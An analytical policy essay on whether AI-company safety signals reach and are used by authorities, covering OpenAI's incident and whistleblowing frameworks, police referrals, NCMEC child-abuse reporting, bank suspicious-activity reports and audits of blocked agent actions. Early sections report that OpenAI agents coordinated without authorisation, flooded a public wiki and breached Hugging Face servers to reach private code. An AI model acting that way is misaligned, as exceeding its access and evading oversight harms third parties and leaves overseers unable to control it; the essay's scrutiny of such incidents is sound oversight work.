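OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company aims to comply with laws such as SB 53 and with the EU code of practice. Under the framework, OpenAI can learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. It then uses an internal response plan to determine how serious the incident is and which teams to notify. OpenAI also analyses whether a law requires an outside report, or whether one is advisable, for example under a voluntary commitment.

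The two documents therefore differ in their tests for what to report and in their audiences. The governance framework mainly covers legally required reports to authorities, while the September framework covers telling the public, whether or not any law applies. For models that OpenAI uses only internally, the governance framework applies only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The September framework's first six reports were all about training runs or unreleased models.

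Neither would have helped much on 27 June unless the staff on call had recognised the problem and known who could stop the test. In its technical report, OpenAI promises changes to its internal response plan that address this more directly. They include triggers that require staff to escalate certain behaviour, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and clearer rules on who can pause or end an activity. In August, OpenAI was still developing the triggers. They would have to be fairly sensitive to catch what the internal team saw in May, before the agents had done any obvious damage.

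Anthropic wrote in September that it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, "with clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". The announcement did not include the criteria or any deadlines, so OpenAI's framework was more concrete. Google does not appear to have published an equivalent.

### Did existing rules cover the wiki episode?

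OpenAI said in September that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed one, the EU code, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025 and sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

This objection is stronger in the Hugging Face case than in the wiki case. A break-in that gives agents control of another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the code requires developers to report within five days. OpenAI could still dispute whether the rules apply. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that they may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI blames for most of the activity. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells a version of GPT-5.6 with its normal safeguards, so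 this would be a weak reason not to report.

The wiki fits the code's categories much less well. Anyone could apparently edit the site, so posting there wasn't obviously a breach of its security. Thousands of unwanted pages are a nuisance for a moderator but hardly serious harm to property.

The code might still have brought the wiki to a regulator's attention indirectly. If OpenAI had to report what happened at Hugging Face as a serious incident, its later reports would have to include patterns from its monitoring that were reasonably connected to that incident. Agents coordinating through a public site in May and June seem reasonably connected to agents coordinating through a software store in July. But the report would have gone to authorities, so the wiki's moderator and the public might have learned nothing from it.

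OpenAI therefore didn't necessarily break a rule by keeping quiet about the wiki, even though it had signed the code. But its signing does weaken the broader claim that companies had no standard to follow. OpenAI could also have told the wiki's operators, without waiting for any standard, that its agents had filled their site with thousands of posts.

Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an AI research organisation, argued that the technology should meet the standards applied to other high-risk scientific research. This is a good answer to OpenAI's explanation, because calling something research usually adds duties towards affected people outside the laboratory, but here it seems to have removed those duties.

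### When an employee thinks a warning was ignored

An OpenAI employee who saw the message board in May and thought nobody was dealing with it could have reported it through a formal channel. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, third parties or society. It encourages staff to try ordinary discussion first. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who sent them.

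Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject. It can send the case to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group of safety leaders) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The route to the board matters when the complaint is about senior leaders. For example, an employee who objected to silence about the wiki might have found that the September framework's appeal to senior leadership went to the same people who had allegedly chosen to stay silent.

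The review is meant to determine whether the right people are making a decision with enough information. Compliance may conclude that they are and take no further action, even if the employee still disagrees. This is a limited test, but it fits the events of 5 July unusually well, because the leaders responsible for the response lacked information that others in the company had. But an employee would have had to realise that the leaders didn't know. Someone who assumed that the security team was already dealing with the message board would have had no reason to complain.

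OpenAI's process for handling AI safety concerns is also weaker than its process for misconduct such as fraud or harassment. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. It promises to follow up on AI safety concerns and say when the review has finished, but it sets no deadline and doesn't treat the review as a formal investigation. The agents at Hugging Face took about two days to get from the first stolen server credentials to the private code, so a month would be far too slow for a similar case.

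Employees can also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and the company promises not to retaliate against anyone who does so in good faith. The policy mentions the California attorney general's hotline, which takes reports of possible SB 53 violations and potentially catastrophic safety problems. Few of the cases in this section would clearly qualify as either, although an employee can report a concern without proving that it qualifies.

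EU whistleblower law adds protection beyond the company's promise. It covers former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers as well as current staff, and OpenAI may not reveal a whistleblower's identity to anyone except authorised staff without the whistleblower's consent, unless the law requires it. Going to the press is riskier. The law may protect people who do so if an internal or official report led to no appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if they reasonably fear that involving an authority would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. An employee who told a journalist about the wiki in July, without first reporting it elsewhere, might have had trouble showing that any of these conditions applied.

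## Evidence that the signals are used

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". The count alone doesn't show that the referrals prevented harm, and Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the announcement didn't name the agencies that received them, give the number that led to arrests, or compare the total with earlier quarters.

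### Four claims about a signal

People often treat a large number of reports as proof that a warning system works. That runs together four claims, each of which needs different data:

| Claim | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Someone received the signal | The recipient's own count, matched to the sender's |
| Someone opened it | A record of who opened each report, and when |
| It led to an action | The outcome of each report, and whether the recipient already knew about the person |
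| The action reduced harm | A comparison with similar cases that nobody reported |

An arrest after a report doesn't prove that the report led to it, because the police may already have been investigating. Proving that the arrest prevented something is even harder.

The comparison in the last row is nearly impossible for rare attacks. Suppose one in 2,000 of the people OpenAI refers would otherwise attack someone, and a referral halves that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 94,000 referred people and as many similar people who weren't referred. Reaching 94,000 referrals would take almost 120 years at 800 a year, and it would be wrong to withhold 94,000 warnings for an experiment. Researchers would have to measure something they can observe sooner, such as how often officers who followed up a referral found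 a weapon, a written plan or a victim already in danger.

### OpenAI's police referrals

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

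This case is decent evidence that a warning sent across a border can lead to an arrest. But it can't be one of the 200, because 54 days before 13 August is 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began. The other story, from a Florida television station, was about a cyberstalking case.

The farmer's lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The sheriff's office in the Florida murder-plan case reportedly received logs without the replies too. The replies matter when an officer has to decide whether someone was planning a crime or writing a story, because the chatbot may have suggested the most alarming details.

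The total of 200 is hard to interpret without the number of cases the reviewers opened. If they opened 400, they referred about half of them, but if they opened 40,000, they referred one in 200. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, so OpenAI made roughly one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users over the quarter. Dangerous conversations may be that rare, the detector may miss most of them, or reviewers may apply a very strict standard for referral.

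OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company says it will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it hasn't committed to particular figures, such as referrals by country or the number of banned accounts.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI can count all of these events itself, but to report what the police did, it would have to ask them. Even a table of how many agencies replied would be more informative than the current total.

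### Bans, appeals and requests from the police

A ban is an action, so a count of bans is evidence that signals lead to something. Anthropic's transparency pages give these totals for 2025:

| | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Pieces of content reported to the US child-safety clearinghouse | 613 | 5,005 |

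The number of bans more than doubled, but the two periods may not be comparable. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy. By January, Anthropic (2026) also listed its consumer and commercial terms and its rules about which countries it serves. Some of the 1.45 million accounts may have been banned only because their users lived in countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

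The eightfold rise in child-safety reports has a similar problem, because better detection could explain much of it. In the earlier period, Anthropic described detecting known images by matching their hashes. In the later period, it also used classifiers, which can catch new material.

It is also unclear from the bans how often a person looked at the evidence. Bans averaged about 7,900 a day in the second half of the year. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take around 82 full-time staff. A large company could afford that, but software could also have made most of the decisions.

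Anthropic reversed only 3.3% of the bans that people appealed in the second half of the year, but the holders of 96% of banned accounts did not appeal. If those bans were wrong just as often, about 47,000 accounts would have lost access by mistake. The true number is probably lower, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than spammers do. Anthropic could estimate it by having someone recheck a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed.

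OpenAI's child-safety figures are much larger. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the clearinghouse between January and June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. The total is not a count of offenders, because several reports can concern the same user or file and some supplement earlier reports, as OpenAI explains in its notes to an earlier edition.

The same page also lists government requests for data, some of which may have come from police following up on these reports. Governments sent OpenAI 794 requests in those six months: 620 for information such as account details, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. Even if every request followed a child-safety report, which is very unlikely, that would be one request for every 159 reports.

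Police may still have used the other 158. A report may already contain everything they need, one request can cover several accounts, and an investigation may start months later. OpenAI could easily mark which requests mention one of its reports, which would give it some evidence of use without waiting for police to share their results.

### AI-related reports of child abuse material

American companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM), online enticement of a child or child sex trafficking must report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit. NCMEC tries to work out where the offence took place and makes the report available to the police there. This is the best-measured channel for signals from AI companies because NCMEC counts the reports itself and publicly names companies whose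 reports it can't use.

It also receives reports of attempts, which most AI incident laws leave out. If a user uploads a child's photograph to an image generator and asks for sexual content, the company may report the user even if a guardrail stopped the request.

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The number with a connection to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, by NCMEC's count. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the last figure:

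| AI-related reports in 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| From Amazon AI Services, with no information anyone could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Some connection to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
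| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming in a chat | 3,000 |

Amazon sent almost three quarters of the AI-related reports. They came from scans of public web data that Amazon planned to train its models on, so there was no user to identify. NCMEC told the Senate that none of Amazon's reports was actionable, because they contained no location or suspect. A company representative had said that the systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

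Nearly all of the reports were also wrong. In a letter to the committee's chairman, Amazon (2026) disclosed that its staff had since reviewed the 1,098,047 detections, confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671. About 0.4% were real, compared with 0.9% in the invented chatbot example earlier. Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little. That works well for cleaning training data, because wrongly discarding a harmless picture does almost no harm, but it is a bad way to decide what to send to investigators.

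Amazon defended itself in a statement to Engadget for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The company said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the information needed to act, and had used a separate channel to keep them apart from its better reports. It also said it didn't have the missing data.

This is only partly convincing. By April 2026, Amazon had found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed images and passed them on. NCMEC can use an address to ask the hosting company to take the image down, even if the address doesn't lead police to a suspect. It sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and removal took an average of 2.6 days. The delay in passing on the addresses may have left some of the 4,376 real images online for months longer than necessary.

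The reporting form made matters worse because it had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with this label, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, objected in January 2026 that at least 78% of the reports involved no AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the misunderstanding spread to a press release for a Senate bill. The checkbox combined different cases under one label, as Bifrost does when it reduces seven Gemini finish reasons to one, and the people misled in this case included legislators.

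Without the retracted reports, the AI-related total for 2025 falls to about 400,000. That is still six times the 2024 figure, but far less than the 22-fold rise in the headline numbers.

### How the reports improved

More than 90% of xAI's 135,000 reports in 2025 originally contained too little about the user for anyone to act on. NCMEC complained, and by 10 January 2026 xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller details, according to a letter from Fernández (2026) at the company. If the resubmissions covered all of the 2025 reports, there were almost five reports for each user. xAI also rebuilt its software so that new reports include names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers where it has them, and internet addresses that help to locate the user.

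xAI had the information all along, so the signal was lost between two databases, much as the reason for a block is lost in a gateway. Somebody who read the reports noticed the problem, told xAI and got it fixed, which is fairly strong evidence that the reports were used. Even so, a user whom xAI first reported in the spring of 2025 might not have been investigated until the following January.

NCMEC later told the Senate that all eight companies in an inquiry had improved their reporting. Amazon now has people check detections from the public web before it reports them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* credits the inquiry, which began in April 2026, for the changes. Public pressure seems to have helped with Amazon, whose letter came two weeks after the senator's. But the inquiry can't explain xAI's resubmissions, which the committee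 also lists, because xAI finished them three months before the inquiry opened.

The law requires companies to report but doesn't specify what a report must contain (The Washington Times, 2026). NCMEC can't easily provide that guidance, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it is a government entity or agent. If it told companies what to look for, their searches could count as warrantless government searches, and courts might throw out the evidence. NCMEC therefore hesitates to put its best practices in writing, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. A future law on reporting violent threats could avoid this problem by listing the required fields itself.

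### From a report to an arrest

NCMEC referred more than 18.8 million reports to law enforcement in 2025 and classed more than 4.5 million as "informational", meaning that the reporting company sent too little information or the image was already circulating widely. The two figures add up to more than the 21.3 million reports received, so they don't give the exact share of reports referred. A referral means only that the police received a usable report, and NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against reading its totals as the number of cases that police opened.

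US police may not be allowed to look at the evidence straight away. In 2021 another appeals court held that they need a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the company viewed it first. A company that automates its reports therefore saves its own staff time but can leave the police needing a warrant. Human review at the company removes false alarms and lets officers open the remaining files without a warrant.

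*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of what happens after a report is made. It draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at NCMEC and technology companies. Officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports, but found it even harder to choose which ones to pursue. Two reports might each describe a man uploading one image, with nothing to indicate which would lead nowhere and which would lead to a child the man was abusing at home.

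Grossman and colleagues found estimates that between 5% and 7.6% of reports sent to US task forces led to an arrest. The lower figure came from testimony to Congress and the higher one from a single officer, so neither is a proper national statistic. Some states publish their own numbers, including Indiana, as reported by the radio station WWBL, and Vermont, in VermontBiz's *AG Clark marks National Child Abuse Prevention Month*:

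| | Indiana, 2025 | Vermont, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 29,635 | 1,082 |
| Investigations | 3,164 (11%) | 293 (27%) |
| Arrests or prosecutions | 499 arrests (1.7%) | 41 prosecutions (3.8%) |
| Children rescued from ongoing abuse | 126 (0.4%) | Not given |

Each percentage is a count divided by the number of reports received that year. The percentages may be too high, because the task forces also find cases in other ways, or too low, because one arrest can resolve dozens of reports about the same man. Vermont's rates may be higher because its reports were more serious or its officers had more time for each one, so they don't prove that its police are better.

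The system can be working even if few reports lead to arrests. One federal employee told the researchers that "it's like a 911 system", in which many calls don't end in a prosecution. The Indiana figures also include a count of people rescued from danger, which nearly all AI safety statistics lack. An officer in another state estimated that 3.8% of its 2022 reports led to a rescue or to outreach to a child being blackmailed with sexual images. Even a tenth of that share would be a strong argument for keeping the system.

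Police also give some feedback on individual companies. Officers said they couldn't act on over 80% of the Snapchat reports they commented on, but commenting is optional, and they may be more likely to do it when a report has wasted their time. The Washington Times says police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports for lack of information. Someone had to open those reports to close them for that reason, but it's unclear whether the percentages cover all reports or only those about enticement and trafficking. Meta (2026), which owns both services, said it was disappointed by NCMEC's description of its reporting.

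These results don't apply directly to reports about violence. Software can recognise a known abuse image, but a report about a violent conversation depends on a prediction. The police may therefore find fewer real cases, or may find real danger but no crime they can charge.

### The experience of banks

For decades, banks have filed suspicious activity reports with the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when a transaction looks like money laundering or another crime. Banks and other businesses, such as casinos, filed more than 4.1 million of these reports in 2025, 8% more than the year before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

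It is much harder to find out what the reports achieved. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes much of this regime, notes that 11.7% of criminal investigations at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began with a suspicious activity report. Judging the burden on banks requires a different figure, the share of reports that started an investigation. Cato estimates that the IRS opened about 2,631 investigations in 2025, which would mean that roughly 308 began with a report, or one for every 13,000 reports filed.

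That ratio understates how useful the reports are, because the IRS is only one of many agencies that use them. Investigators also search the reports for people they already suspect, so a report can be useful without starting an investigation. Sources told BuzzFeed News in 2020 that nobody reads most of the reports, but an investigator who searches the database for a name may still find an unread one years later. FinCEN (2026) also uses the reports to publish analyses of criminal trends, which can draw on thousands of reports without anyone following up each one.

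The government lacks good data on results. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that the Justice Department lead an effort to develop a way to track the outcomes of money-laundering investigations across government. Banks and other institutions also filed about 167 million reports on large cash transactions in ten years. In a separate review of these reports, GAO urged FinCEN to reduce the number that go unused, for example by raising the reporting threshold. AI regulators could avoid much of this problem if, from the first day, they numbered every report and required the recipient to record its outcome.

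The comparison with AI has limits. A bank has checked its customer's identity, while a chatbot company may have only an e-mail address. Financial transactions leave records, so a bank's report that sits unread for a year can still help to convict someone, whereas a warning about a shooting may be useless within a week. Banks also face penalties for failing to report, which encourages them to file when in doubt, while OpenAI chose whom to report in its 200 referrals. The bank figures are therefore less useful for judging how the police treat AI referrals now than for estimating what might happen if governments made AI companies report every suspicious conversation.

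### Testing whether deployers review their blocks

Hospitals, employers and other deployers hold many of the signals that never reach a provider or the police. To use these signals, they need to log their agents' actions, have someone review the blocks, and make changes afterwards.

Researchers could survey companies about whether they review the actions their guardrails block, but the results could be badly distorted if the companies that reply differ from those that don't. FinCEN, which surveys the agencies that use its reports, has had to disclose limitations in the data. It told GAO in January 2026 that it had asked its contractor to check whether the people who didn't respond differed from those who did. Suppose researchers contact 1,000 companies, 200 reply, and 160 of those say they review blocked actions. The rate among respondents would be 80%, but if none of the other 800 companies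 review theirs, the rate among all 1,000 would be 16%.

An auditor would get better evidence by asking for specific records than by asking about a policy. The auditor could pick 50 blocks at random from the past three months and ask the company to show who opened each one and what they decided. If somebody had opened five of them, the auditor could be fairly confident that the company opens between 3% and 22% of its blocks. This check would take perhaps a day, and a company couldn't pass it by writing a good policy just before the audit.

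Published usage figures rarely show whether anyone used the signals. The figure from Gusto, the payroll company mentioned earlier, counts sessions with a denial but doesn't show whether anyone there read the denials. Changes to the rules are also ambiguous evidence, because many Claude Code users responded to permission prompts by writing rules that reduced the number of prompts they saw. An auditor should therefore ask whether a change tightened or loosened the rule and which event prompted it.

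### Checking the first results of AI incident rules

The laws on AI incidents have had little time to produce public results. California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, and neither New York's law nor the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems has taken effect yet.

Low first totals could mean that there were few incidents or that companies reported few of them. An authority could estimate which by comparing its reports with incidents that became public in some other way, such as through researchers or victims. If outsiders have found ten incidents that companies should have reported, and the authority has reports on six of them, companies seem to be reporting about 60%. If the authority holds 30 reports in total, the real number of incidents is probably around 50.

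Even 50 may be too low, because companies are more likely to report incidents that outsiders already know about. The share of hidden incidents they report could be well below 60%. California plans to publish only anonymised totals, so outsiders couldn't match the cases and the Office of Emergency Services would have to.
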